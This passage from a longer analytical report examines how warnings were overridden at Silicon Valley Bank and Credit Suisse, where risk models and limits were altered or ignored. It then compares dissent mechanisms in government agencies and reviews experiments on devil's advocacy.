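The bank treated a second model the same way. In August 2022 its liquidity stress test, which estimates whether a bank could meet withdrawals in a crisis, indicated a shortfall of about $18 billion over 30 days. In October managers changed the method for two items, which cut the cash the test required by about $13 billion. The Federal Reserve could not determine their intent. An honest modeller might change either model this way, but two changes that each reduced a breach are harder to attribute to chance.

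SVB also dropped EVE without explanation from the annual report it filed two weeks before it failed, according to Bloomberg Law. Most US banks disclose only the effect of interest rates on earnings, according to Risk.net's *Hear no EVE, see no EVE*, but SVB had published EVE for a decade and stopped when the figure looked bad.

### Eight months without a chief risk officer

In February 2022 SVB's chief executive told supervisors he intended to replace the chief risk officer. Supervisors and the bank had concluded that she lacked the experience for a large bank. She left in April, and the bank did not fill the post until December. Until then, a committee of senior risk officers ran the second line. Many of them were new, and in August they were still making their first assessments of the bank's risks. Prakash (2023) reported the vacancy on the day SVB failed, in *Silicon Valley Bank had no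 official chief risk officer for 8 months*.

The CRO vacancy cannot explain why the bank approved the deposit assumption, because the risk committee received the proposal while the CRO was still in post. The vacancy may have mattered more afterwards, when SVB removed its last hedges against rising rates, loosened the liquidity test and approved a $294 million dividend to its parent company. No single executive then led the second line or had a clear duty to tell the board if the second line disagreed.

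A CRO probably would not have stopped these decisions, since SVB had one during the earlier years of breaches. On 16 December managers told the board's risk committee that the financial risk department now rated both market and liquidity risk "high". SVB still paid the dividend at the end of the month.

The former CRO is among 17 executives and directors whom the FDIC sued in January 2025. Her lawyers called the suit "outrageous" and said she had given sound advice before she left, according to *FDIC sues 17 former Silicon Valley Bank executives over collapse* (2025). Federal rules required SVB's parent company to have an experienced CRO. Supervisors could have cited the vacancy as a violation but chose not to, because the bank was looking for a successor.

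### Executives' pay and the supervisors' criticisms

Supervisors found almost no link between executives' bonuses and risk management, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, another part of the review. The bonuses depended on return on equity and shareholder returns. Executives missed their 2021 objective of bringing risk management up to large-bank standards, but this did not reduce their bonuses. The directors who set pay worried that cutting it would lead executives to leave, because rivals already paid more. SVB paid cash bonuses for 2022 on 10 March 2023, the day it failed.

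Silicon Valley Bank and its parent had 31 open supervisory findings when the bank failed, about three times as many as similar firms. In May 2022 supervisors had demanded immediate action on the board's oversight, the risk management programme and internal audit.

Supervisors were much gentler about interest-rate risk. Examiners saw in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations that SVB had breached its limits on economic value of equity (EVE), but they raised their concerns only as advice or spoken observations. A single examiner had two to three weeks to cover interest-rate risk and bond investments, and in some years liquidity and model risk as well. In January 2022, SVB told supervisors about the planned change to its deposit assumption, and they recorded no concern.

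Supervisors examined the bank's model risk management in July and August 2022, three months after the change, and made no findings, according to the inspector general's list of examinations. That examination may not have covered the interest-rate models. In November the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *2022 CAMELS Exam* (2022), a letter to the chief executive, criticised the bank's interest-rate simulations. The model had predicted that net interest income would rise with interest rates, but that income was falling. Supervisors had postponed a full examination of interest-rate risk until the third quarter of 2023.

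### Competence, incentives and influence at SVB

The evidence for these judgements comes mostly from supervisors who were also explaining their own mistakes. The law firm Davis Polk criticised the Federal Reserve's review as rushed and considered the inspector general's report more independent. The two reports largely agree, though, about the bank's weak lines of defence.

SVB's competence was poor. It modelled only equal changes in short-term and long-term rates, did no back-testing and had directors with little experience of large banks. But it did not take advanced skills to notice that the bank had more than doubled an assumption as rates were rising, and some staff apparently noticed.

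SVB's executives clearly had bad incentives, because their bonuses rewarded short-term profit. The official findings don't describe how SVB paid or promoted the validators who should have challenged them, so the validators could have stayed silent because they were afraid, lacked the skill or believed nobody would listen.

The evidence is strongest that influence failed. The bank had limits, a procedure for breaches and a risk department with a formal role in approving the response, yet it breached the limits for years. Internal audit could not get the problems it found fixed. The board's risk committee heard about the breaches, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board did. The board's statement of acceptable risk covered only the effect of falling interest rates on income.

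Better validators alone would probably have changed little, because SVB already had a measure that showed the danger and managers responded by altering the measure.

### Whether the model sank the bank

Many people would say that business decisions sank SVB and that the model mattered little. Claims Journal's *FDIC Sues 17 Former Silicon Valley Bank Executives, Directors Over Collapse* (2025) reports that the FDIC blamed the purchase of unhedged long-term bonds and the dividend. The inspector general called the complete removal of the hedges "a significant error". In February 2026 a federal judge ruled that the former officers could be held to an ordinary negligence standard, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-SVB Officers Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield* (2026). The ruling makes the FDIC's case easier to prove but does not decide whether its account is true.

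The timing supports this view. By the end of 2021, SVB already owned $98 billion of bonds that it had classified as held to maturity, which let it ignore changes in their market price. If it sold some of them, it would generally have had to revalue them all. If a validator had blocked the new assumption in April 2022, the bank would still have held the same bonds and been in breach of a limit it had long ignored.

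The hedges also explain less of the damage than people often assume. They covered only the bonds that SVB was free to sell, which accounted for $2.5 billion of its $17.7 billion of unrealised losses at the end of 2022. Even a perfect hedge of those bonds would have left losses of about $15 billion. But it could have reduced the $1.8 billion loss that SVB announced on 8 March, and the run might then have started later or not at all.

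An accurate EVE figure would not have predicted the run either. Actual and expected withdrawals over two days came to about 85 per cent of deposits, whereas even the older assumption was that deposits would stay for 5.5 years.

The bond purchases of 2020 and 2021 did the most harm, and the EVE limits were the bank's own means of restraining them. If the breaches of late 2020 had forced SVB to buy shorter-term bonds, its losses would have been much smaller. The failure to enforce the limits therefore probably contributed a good deal to the collapse, while the changed assumption contributed little. At most, the change removed the breach for a few months in 2022, when the breach might have given someone grounds to object to removing the last hedges.

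## Credit Suisse: the warnings about Greensill and Archegos

In March 2021 Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, closed four investment funds connected to the financier Lex Greensill. In the same month a client called Archegos Capital Management defaulted, which cost the bank about $5.5 billion. Its rival UBS agreed to take it over two years later. Some of Credit Suisse's risk staff had warned about both clients. They were credit officers, who judge whether a client can pay, not model validators, but like validators they needed enough influence to change what the bank did.

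### Greensill and the overruled risk manager

Greensill's business was supply chain finance. If a manufacturer bought steel for $100 and had 90 days to pay, Greensill might pay the steelmaker $98 at once and later collect the $100 from the manufacturer. From 2017 Greensill turned claims like this into securities and sold them to the Credit Suisse funds, whose investors lost money if the buyers did not pay. The bank had described the risk as low in its documents, and clients had about $10 billion in the funds when it closed them.

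FINMA (2023), the Swiss financial regulator, found that the bank's asset management company knew little about the claims and had little control over them. Greensill itself chose and checked the claims, and arranged the insurance that was supposed to cover most of them. Over time it also sold the funds future claims, based on sales that companies only expected to make. In the example, the steelmaker would receive money for steel that nobody had ordered yet. Some of these companies had doubtful credit. Credit Suisse did not at first understand what the change meant, and it did not know how many of the claims anyone was legally bound to pay.

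Journalists repeatedly sent critical questions to Credit Suisse's executive board, and FINMA questioned the group's governing bodies. There was also a warning from inside the bank. Greensill was planning a stock market listing with Credit Suisse and needed a loan first. The risk manager responsible for the loan identified several risks in Greensill's business model and recommended refusing the loan, but a senior manager overruled him.

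The risk manager's objection was about Greensill's whole business. The four funds also depended on that business, so the objection should have led the bank to examine them as well. FINMA found that senior managers discussed Greensill repeatedly, but usually only in response to a particular event or request, and that nobody in senior management regularly looked at all the risks together.

The bank also gave the critical questions to the employees who ran the Greensill relationship, and it repeatedly questioned Lex Greensill himself and relied on his answers. FINMA concluded that the bank therefore made partly false and overly positive statements to the regulator about how the claims were selected and how exposed the funds were to certain debtors. This is like asking a model's developer to validate the model and then sending the answer to the examiner.

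### How the bank measured its exposure to Archegos

Archegos invested the personal fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager whose previous firm had pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated Archegos's default for a committee of Credit Suisse's directors and interviewed more than 80 current and former employees of the bank. Its findings are in Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

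Archegos mostly used total return swaps. In these swaps, the bank pays the client any rise in the price of a share, and the client pays the bank any fall, plus interest. The bank usually buys the share itself, so price changes alone do not cost it anything. It loses money if the price falls and the client cannot pay, because the share is then worth less than the bank paid for it. To protect itself, the bank takes a deposit at the start, called initial margin.

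Credit Suisse fixed this deposit in dollars for the life of the swap, typically two years. Suppose Archegos deposits $7.50 on a $100 share and the price doubles. The bank pays Archegos its $100 gain, but the deposit is still $7.50, now less than 4 per cent of the share's value. If the price then falls by 10 per cent and Archegos cannot pay, the bank loses $20 and has $7.50 to cover it. A client on dynamic margin would have had to add to the deposit as the price rose.

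Until 2019 Archegos deposited 15 to 25 per cent on its swaps and never breached its limits on them. It then asked for better terms, saying that another bank offered them, and Credit Suisse cut the standard deposit to 7.5 per cent. Credit Suisse's reasoning was sensible at the time, because most of the swaps were bets on falling prices, which offset the shares that Archegos held through another part of the bank. Archegos also agreed to deposit more on any holding larger than two days' trading in that share. Credit Suisse apparently never enforced this condition, although many holdings later exceeded the threshold. Archegos began using the swaps to bet on rising prices instead, and by September 2020 its average deposit was 5.9 per cent.

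Credit officers in the second line set limits on two estimates of what the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, both after allowing for the deposit. Potential exposure was the largest loss the bank expected at a 95 per cent confidence level, so it ignored the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. Scenario exposure was the loss after a specified market fall. The most relevant scenario assumed that share prices fell by 30 per cent in developed markets and 45 per cent in Japan and emerging markets.

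The scenario could understate the possible losses of a client who had a few large holdings and also bet against the market. Suppose a client bets $10 billion that a handful of companies will rise and $6 billion that the whole market will fall. If every share falls by 30 per cent, the client loses $3 billion on the first bet and gains $1.8 billion on the second, a net loss of $1.2 billion. If only the handful of companies fall by 30 per cent, the client loses $3 billion. During 2020 the bank encouraged Archegos to bet against the market, which lowered the measured exposure but gave little protection against a fall in its main holdings.

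### Eleven months of breaches

Archegos began to breach its potential exposure limit regularly in the spring of 2020. From mid-July it was over its scenario limit almost every week until it defaulted.

| Date | Estimate | Exposure | Limit | What the bank did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2020 | Potential exposure | $203m | $20m | Kept the existing deposits |
| 22 July 2020 | Severe scenario | $828m | $250m | Planned higher deposits but never introduced them |
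| 24 August 2020 | Potential exposure | $528m | $20m | Agreed to judge Archegos by a milder scenario |
| 1 September 2020 | Milder scenario | Nearly $500m | $250m | Discussed Archegos in committee without setting a deadline |
| 8 January 2021 | Potential exposure | $46m | $20m | Raised the limit to $50m |
| 17 February 2021 | Potential exposure | $550m | $50m | Obtained $500m more in initial margin |
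| 12 March 2021 | Potential exposure | $227m | $50m | Continued paying Archegos collateral it had left with the bank |

The first line had its own risk team in Prime Services, the division that served hedge funds. This team dealt with Archegos and was supposed to keep it within the limits. In April 2020 a credit officer asked the team whether it was comfortable with the deposits, and the team said yes. Archegos had lost so much money that the bank was entitled to end the swaps, but the bank chose not to.

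In July the first-line team suggested a deposit that would rise as Archegos's bets became more one-sided. The credit officers took almost three weeks to call this sensible, and nobody put it into effect. In late August they insisted that Archegos could not add to its swaps betting on rising prices without larger deposits. Two weeks later the business renewed $78 million of these swaps for two years with a deposit of 7.5 per cent.

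A new committee of senior business and risk executives discussed Archegos on 29 September. The bank had created the committee after the hedge fund Malachite defaulted in March 2020. The default cost the bank $214 million, and Malachite had brought in less than $7 million of revenue. The committee asked the credit officers to report any changes and to bring Archegos back at "a future meeting", which took place more than five months later.

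In February 2021 the credit officer in charge of hedge funds told the first-line team that Archegos should deposit about $1 billion more. The team's head replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The bank asked for $750 million and got $500 million, of which $466 million was money Archegos already held at the bank and could have withdrawn. Preventing its withdrawal was useful, but only about $34 million of the deposit was new money.

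The bank's engineers had meanwhile calculated that Archegos would owe another $3 billion if its swaps followed the rules that already applied to its other holdings. The head of the first-line team apparently did not pass this figure to the credit officers. He had an analyst write milder rules, under which Archegos would owe about $1.3 billion, and proposed them to Archegos on 24 February. Archegos kept putting off a reply.

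When the committee met again on 8 March, it could see that Archegos had $20 billion of swaps, four times the next-largest client's total. It told the first-line team to ask Archegos for $250 million if the talks made no progress by the middle of the following week. None of the members could later recall where that figure came from, and the bank never collected the money.

Three days after the meeting, the analyst pointed out that about 60 per cent of the $2.5 billion in gains that Archegos had left with the bank would cover the whole deposit under the new rules. The bank could have demanded the deposit at three days' notice. Instead, it paid Archegos $2.4 billion between 11 and 19 March. The contract entitled Archegos to its gains, and the credit officers and the first-line team approved each payment because at least $500 million would remain.

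From 22 March several of Archegos's largest holdings, including the media company ViacomCBS, fell sharply. On the evening of 24 March Archegos told the bank that it could not meet the next day's demand for about $2.7 billion. The chief executive of the investment bank and the group's CRO recalled that this was the first they had heard of Archegos. The bank ended the swaps on 26 March.

Credit Suisse's loss was more than 300 times the roughly $16 million it had earned from Archegos in 2020. If it had kept $1.5 billion as a deposit in March, and nothing else had changed, the loss would have been about a quarter smaller. Paul, Weiss declined to estimate what other decisions might have saved. Better terms did not fully protect other banks. Archegos had told Credit Suisse that all its other banks adjusted their deposits as prices changed, yet Nomura lost about $2.9 billion and Morgan Stanley about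 $1 billion.

### A distrusted model and a milder test

The bank's staff had a reason to ignore the first limit. In January 2020 Credit Suisse replaced its old model of potential exposure, which used past market movements. For swaps it adopted a simplified method, then switched to a more detailed simulation in December 2020. Both gave higher and more erratic figures than the old model, and some early figures were wrong because of data or calculation errors. The credit officers and the first-line team therefore tended to investigate large figures before acting on them, or to disregard them.

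This doubt about the model was reasonable, and a validator might have raised it too, but it lasted more than a year without anyone settling what to do in the meantime. In late January 2021 the estimate for Archegos rose from $331 million to $721 million in one day, and specialists took until 2 February to confirm that the new model's figures were valid. Later that month the old model gave $195 million, almost four times the limit, which the bank had just raised, so Archegos was in breach under either model. The new model's estimate then fell to about $220,000 on 5 March, three weeks before the default. The $500 million deposit explained only part of that fall, so the staff were right to distrust the model, but they should not have waited because of it.

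The bank also softened the second measure. In late August 2020 the head of the first-line team asked the credit officers to assume a fall of 20 per cent in developed markets instead of 30 per cent. He argued that Archegos's shares were easy to sell and that the bank could end the swaps on any day. The credit officers agreed and used the milder scenario until February 2021. Archegos's exposure was still 238 per cent of the limit on 4 February. Under the severe scenario the exposure was about $1.4 billion, which was only about a quarter of the eventual loss.

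A third change concerned the bank's British subsidiaries. The one that held the swaps normally limited the scenario loss to $400 million for a client with Archegos's credit rating. In October the credit officers asked to raise the limit temporarily to $900 million, partly because a sudden demand for larger deposits might do "irreversible damage to the client relationship", and the subsidiary's CRO approved the increase. In December the bank moved the swaps to another British subsidiary with a limit of $800 million, which Archegos immediately breached.

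In January 2021 the credit officers lowered Archegos's credit rating, which normally meant a $10 million limit on potential exposure. In the same review they recommended an exceptional limit of $50 million. Archegos's exposure was then about $46 million, so the new limit would have ended the breach of the existing one, but within days the exposure passed $140 million. The credit officers also doubled the scenario limit to $500 million. Their analyst had entered Archegos's borrowing in the rating model as four to five times its capital, when it was about six times. The correct figure would have lowered the rating by another notch.

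### The people who could have objected

In September 2020 the analyst who covered Archegos complained to his supervisor that the people he trusted to resist the business had left the first-line team, and that "a salesperson" now ran it. The previous head of the team had died in an accident that February. Executives replaced him with a man who had spent 13 years in sales and marketing on the swaps business, had never worked in risk, and had looked after Archegos as a client. He remained the bank's main contact with Archegos.

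He presumably understood what Archegos wanted better than a newcomer would, but he had to demand money from a client he had spent years trying to please. He told Paul, Weiss that he did not reopen the terms of existing swaps because Archegos would have seen that as going back on a deal. He also said that the oversight committee had approved his gradual approach.

The bank had also cut the number of people who could challenge him. Between 2019 and March 2021, 37 of the 94 managing directors in its risk function left, most of them involuntarily, and about 80 per cent of the new managing directors were promoted internally. In the Americas, Prime Services lost 44 per cent of its staff between 2015 and 2020. The first-line analyst for Archegos covered about 100 clients, compared with 15 to 20 in his previous job. The business did not fund a software change costing about $150,000 that would have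 adjusted deposits for rising prices if clients agreed.

Junior staff were candid, but their seniors made little use of the information and authority they had. The investment bank's chief risk officer held the same post at the two British subsidiaries and co-chaired the oversight committee, so nobody in a separate post checked his judgement when he approved the temporary increase and later the higher limit. Under the committee's rules, a case went to the investment bank's chief executive only if members disagreed. The risk executives went along with the business, so the case went no further.

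Breaches also had few consequences. Internal audit reported in October 2020 that the credit officers had 1,004 open limit breaches. Of these, 180 came from new trades or collateral movements and had been open for an average of 47 days, while 824 came from market movements and had been open for an average of 100 days. Audit blamed the delays partly on the lack of deadlines. Traders executed Archegos's trades without checking whether they would breach its limits. Executives received a weekly report that included Archegos, but it appeared in the board's papers only on page 47 of an appendix.

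After Archegos defaulted, Credit Suisse moved 195 clients to adjustable deposits in 90 days, compared with four in the previous six months. Bloomberg reported that the bank removed nine executives, recovered about $70 million in pay and penalised 23 people in all. These penalties may make future executives more careful, but staff in 2020 had little reason to expect them.

### What the inquiries blamed

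Paul, Weiss put most of the blame on the managers of Prime Services, who had pursued short-term profit and failed to control a client whose risks were obvious. It put less blame on risk staff, who had accepted the business's arguments and set no deadlines. The lawyers found no fraud or ill intent at the bank, thought Archegos had probably deceived it, and did not fault the design of its controls. Each of the two co-heads of Prime Services told them that he was not responsible for American swap clients and had known little about Archegos, although both received the weekly reports.

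The lawyers' view of the controls seems too generous. A committee that refers cases upwards only when its members disagree is badly designed if they rarely disagree. So is a structure in which one person approves the same risk in several roles. On Greensill, FINMA did find serious deficiencies in the bank's organisation, and concluded that the bank had seriously breached its duty to identify, limit and monitor risks over a period of years.

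The inquiries also had different clients. Credit Suisse's directors commissioned the Archegos report at the bank's expense, and its finding that nobody had warned the board suited them. The finding may still be right, and the report is harsh about the bank. But *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, a Risk.net commentary, points out that the report does not discuss American rules that require a swap dealer's board or chief executive to review quarterly risk reports. A senior executive who read those reports might have noticed the breaches much earlier.

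American staff ran swaps held by British subsidiaries, as the British supervisor, the PRA, described in its final notice to the bank. Paul, Weiss did not think the arrangement mattered, but it accepted that having several subsidiaries with different limits made it possible to move a breach from one to another instead of ending it.

Credit Suisse (2021) accepted all the findings on Archegos and called the default a turning point for its risk management. When FINMA published its Greensill findings in February 2023, the chief executive, Ulrich Körner, welcomed the end of the investigation and said it confirmed much of the bank's own review, according to NECN. Burroughes (2023) reported in *Regulator Concludes Actions Against Credit Suisse Over Greensill Saga* that the bank also noted FINMA had not ordered it to give up any profits.

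FINMA ordered the executive board to periodically review about 500 of the bank's most important client relationships. The bank also had to record the responsibilities of its around 600 most senior managers and penalise those who did not organise their areas to prevent misconduct. This addressed a problem in both cases, where nobody was clearly responsible for the risk. FINMA opened proceedings against four former managers, whom it did not name. To ban someone from the industry, it has to prove that the person's own breach of duty caused the violation, which is difficult when a dozen people each agreed to a short delay.

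At Silicon Valley Bank, a changed assumption about deposits brought the measured risk back within its limit for a few months. Credit Suisse also adopted a milder test and raised its limits, but Archegos remained over them for most of the year before it defaulted. The bank's managers could read about the breaches every week, but its rules did not require them to act.

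## Devil's advocates, red cells and dissent channels

Governments, like banks, have trouble getting senior people to act on warnings. They have tried several ways of making officials deal with unwelcome views, often after a disaster that somebody had warned about.

A government can appoint a person or unit, usually called a devil's advocate, to argue against the prevailing view. It can set up a red cell, a small group of analysts who are free to write about possibilities their colleagues have neglected but don't have to contradict anyone. Or it can open a dissent channel, a protected way for any employee to object to a decision.

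| Design | Who objects | Who reads the objection | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | Appointed staff, who must argue the opposite case | The people who hold the prevailing view, and their superiors | Usually nobody |
| Red cell | Appointed staff, who choose what to write | Senior officials, if they want to | Nobody |
| Dissent channel | Any employee who disagrees | An official named in the rules | That official or a more senior one, often in writing |

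### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Egypt launched a surprise attack on Israel on Yom Kippur in October 1973, after Israeli military intelligence misread the Egyptian president's intentions. A commission of inquiry recommended a permanent critic. In 1974 military intelligence created a control department to check and contradict the assessments of its other branches, according to Al Majalla. Israelis often call the department Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic expression meaning that the opposite turned out to be true.

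The department later shrank to a handful of staff, according to The Cipher Brief's *One year later*. Bar (2024) writes in *7 October* that the army also lowered the rank of the department's commander and that the department had lost its relevance by October 2023.

Its head nevertheless challenged the army's view of Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, four times in one week. Most of the army thought that Hamas wanted quiet. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a report by Israel's Channel 12, gives this sequence for 2023:

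- On 21 September he sent a note to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the political leadership.
- On 26 September he sent them a second note and made the same case at an annual strategic assessment meeting.
- On 27 September he repeated it at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence.

He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because it saw Israel and Saudi Arabia moving towards normal relations and its rival, the Palestinian Authority, recovering. Hamas attacked ten days after his last warning. It killed at least 1,195 people and abducted 251, according to CTC Sentinel (2024).

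This account depends on a letter that the officer wrote in December 2023, when he had a reason to show that he had been right. But he wrote that the notes had gone to all the decision-makers, so any of them could have contradicted him if that was false. In the passages quoted from the letter, he predicts a confrontation but doesn't describe its scale, so a general could have agreed with him and expected only another exchange of rockets.

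The report describes no reply from any recipient. Wide circulation may have made a reply less likely, because no single recipient had to say whether the officer was right.

A unit like this also tends to lose standing in quiet years. If it had warned every year of a surprise attack on the scale of 1973, it would have been wrong 49 times before it was right. Budget officials who looked at that record after 20 years would have seen little reason to give the unit good staff or a senior commander, even if the warnings were worth having.

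### The CIA's Red Cell

The 1973 war also led William Colby, then head of the CIA, to propose formal devil's advocacy for the US intelligence agencies, but the government neither created a unit nor issued a directive, according to *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*. The article argues that lessons from this failure helped lead to the Red Cell, which CIA director George Tenet created the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

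In *The Early Years of Intel Integration*, Clement describes a small group made up mainly of CIA analysts. They wrote about terrorist threats at first and later about most regions and subjects. Other analysts rotated through the group. Rotation brings in people who know the evidence, but they may hesitate to embarrass an office they will soon return to, much as a validator who hopes to join the developers may hesitate to criticize them. According to the blog Isegoria, Tenet told the group to tell him things that others did not and to make senior officials uncomfortable.

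It is hard to judge whether the Red Cell has changed decisions. An official who reads about an unlikely attack, thinks about it and does nothing may have made good use of the paper, but the record would be the same if the official had never opened it. The group can be wrong nine times out of ten and still be valuable if the tenth paper describes something nobody else had imagined. This freedom to be wrong also makes the papers easy to put aside, since they rarely require a decision.

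### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The US State Department has an internal Dissent Channel through which its staff can object to policy. The department normally requires officials to submit some statements about its work for review in advance, but it exempts views sent through the channel (State Department, 2026), so a supervisor can't use the review to block or edit an objection.

The remaining evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns careers. The department replaced a diversity criterion for hiring and promotion with one called "fidelity", according to Fox News. A senior official said the department should judge diplomats on how faithfully they represent the country abroad. A diplomat can carry out a policy faithfully and still object to it in private, so the criterion doesn't forbid dissent. But someone deciding whether to sign a dissent message may doubt that a promotion panel will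 agree.

The diplomats' professional association still gives awards for constructive dissent, and the Foreign Service Journal's *Honoring Excellence and Constructive Dissent* (2026) lists those for 2025, including posthumous ones. An award from colleagues may comfort a dissenter, but the department decides promotions.

### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission answers dissenters

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has published much more about its procedures. An employee who disagrees with a draft can file a non-concurrence before managers make the decision. An employee who disagrees with an established position can file a differing professional opinion, which the NRC (2023) handles as follows:

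1. The employee describes the agency's position, the objection, and what might happen if the agency doesn't change course.
2. A programme manager checks that the objection is eligible and may try to settle the dispute informally.
3. The agency appoints a panel, normally of three people, one of them from a list that the employee can suggest. The chair normally comes from a different office from the one that will decide, and can't be the employee's direct boss or that person's boss.
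4. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the employee, investigates them and writes a report.
5. The director of the office that issued the disputed position decides whether to change it. The director must explain the decision in writing, in enough detail for an independent reader to follow.
6. The employee can appeal to the agency's top manager or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

The panel must ignore the employee's qualifications and possible motives. This rule is useful because colleagues often dismiss critics as having a grudge. An employee who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to file the opinion. Managers may not mark anyone down for using the procedure.

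The process is weakest at the decision, because the director who makes it runs the office that took the disputed position and isn't bound by the panel's recommendations. In a small bank, the head of modelling may similarly decide a validator's objection. The appeal partly makes up for this weakness. Employees who lose must carry out the decision even if they still disagree.

Staff filed 28 of these opinions between 2004 and 2014, two or three a year, according to the NRC (2014). The agency decided 24 and one employee withdrew theirs, so three were apparently still open. The NRC did not say how many of the 24 decisions changed its position, which would show the most about the procedure's influence.

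It surveyed the twelve people who had filed opinions and still worked at the agency, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. Six had received an award. These answers are encouraging, but the group was small, and the survey left out everyone who had resigned or retired, including anyone who left because of how the agency had treated them.

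The wider staff were less confident. Only 15 per cent would have been unwilling to use the procedure, but 18 per cent thought it could affect their career development and another 46 per cent were unsure.

### The faster procedure of 2026

Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the NRC cut its target for deciding a differing professional opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Non-concurrences had taken 59 business days, and their new target is 11 to 15. Staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or fewer.

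Congress had told the agency to keep delays in proportion to the safety significance of the dissent. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced reactors, had argued for the same thing. Staff now rank each objection by safety significance, check whether the agency has already answered it, and work on it full time instead of fitting it around other duties. In two trials with non-concurrences, they finished in an average of 7.5 business days. Nuclear News mentions no trial with differing professional opinions. Panels reviewing those used to have 75 business days for their report alone.

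A case from the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona shows both the benefit and the danger of dissent channels. Lochbaum (2017) recounts in *NRC's Decision Making*, a Union of Concerned Scientists post, that one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days with only one. The owner asked for 21 days and then for 62, and NRC staff filed differing professional opinions against the approvals.

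Suppose an employee had objected on day 21. Under the old target of 135 business days, the answer would have come around day 210, about five months after the 62 days ended. The faster procedure helps the dissenter in a case like this, because the new target would bring an answer by about day 50, while the reactor might still be running with one generator.

Ranking objections is riskier. At Palo Verde, the staff and their managers presumably disagreed about how dangerous it was to run with one generator, so whoever ranked the objection would have had to settle much of that dispute before the review began. The agency would do better to record the reasons for a ranking and let the employee contest it.

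### Experiments on appointed dissenters

Management researchers have tested appointed critics in laboratory exercises where small groups plan a strategy. In devil's advocacy, some members criticise the proposed plan without having to offer an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, some members build a rival plan on opposite assumptions and the group debates both. Researchers compare both kinds of group with groups that seek consensus or follow an expert's advice.

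Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, reviewed more than 20 years of research and reported that both methods improved on expert advice given without conflict. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, reported that groups using either method also made better strategic decisions than groups that sought consensus. They reasoned that conflict makes better use of what each member knows. Groups using either method produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than the average of their own members.

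The choice between the two methods seems to matter less. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. The devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions but took longer to make their plans. Each method had only about a dozen groups, so another experiment could easily rank them differently.

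Participants in these exercises, even real executives, have no money or reputation at stake in the imaginary company. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) followed fast-advancing middle managers over time, which is closer to office life. A manager whose bonus depends on the plan would probably take criticism of it less well.

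Psychologists have tested whether an appointed critic works as well as a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one experiment. Each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments that the researchers had written in advance and attributed to three other people. Two agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. The third either agreed as well or argued for high compensation.

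In the versions where B disagreed, some participants understood that B believed the argument, while others learned that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B made the same arguments to both groups. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them, separating original thoughts from paraphrases of what the participants had read. When B was a devil's advocate, participants mostly thought of ways to support the view they already held.

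*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned argument, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion was unknown. Judged by the number and quality of the solutions that people produced, the sincere dissenter did better than all three, so uncertainty about what the devil's advocate really believed does not seem to explain the difference.

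For anyone whose job is to criticise, the most worrying result is the one for the devil's advocate who openly agreed with the argument. It suggests that people discount an assigned objection even when they know the critic believes it.

### Do people ignore a critic who is playing a part?

Many people say that appointed dissenters have no effect because everyone knows they are playing a part. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth argued that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. The experiments largely support her, since identical arguments had different effects depending on whether the person making them seemed to believe them.

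Participants responded to the devil's advocate by defending their own view, which may be worse than ignoring the critic, because a committee could leave the meeting more confident than before. These results are consistent with the management experiments, which compared appointed dissent with no dissent. An appointed critic seems to be better than none and worse than a sincere one. A bank with a sincere critic on its staff should therefore listen to that person before it appoints somebody to play the role.

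A busy general can also reasonably skip the notes of a devil's advocate who has to object to every assessment, because the objection itself reveals nothing. If 5 per cent of an agency's assessments are wrong, a disputed one still has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. Now suppose that the critic may agree, and objects to 80 per cent of the wrong assessments and 10 per cent of the right ones. An assessment that draws an objection then has about a 30 per cent chance of being wrong (0.04 / 0.135), so the general should read that critic's notes.

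This explains why people skip the notes, but not why they dismiss arguments from people who have read the evidence and believe what they say. Israeli officers dismissed such warnings too. Shortly before the attack, a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, wrote to senior intelligence officers that Hamas's plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel responded to the sergeant's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me", according to IDA, an American defence research institute. Lawfare reports that soldiers who watched the Gaza border also said their superiors had ignored them, and that one report had warned that Hamas planned to take 200 to 250 hostages.

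These people were sincere, and some of their warnings were more specific than those from the head of the devil's advocate unit. Their failure suggests that the audience's beliefs and the critic's rank mattered more than whether the critic had been assigned to object. The test is imperfect because the sergeant and the border soldiers were junior, and their superiors may have doubted their judgement for that reason. CTC Sentinel blames an accumulation of problems at the political and intelligence levels, so a more persuasive critic might have changed little.

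Dozens of intelligence reservists, some of them lieutenant colonels, later accused military intelligence of continuing to stifle dissent, according to Ynet's *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability*.

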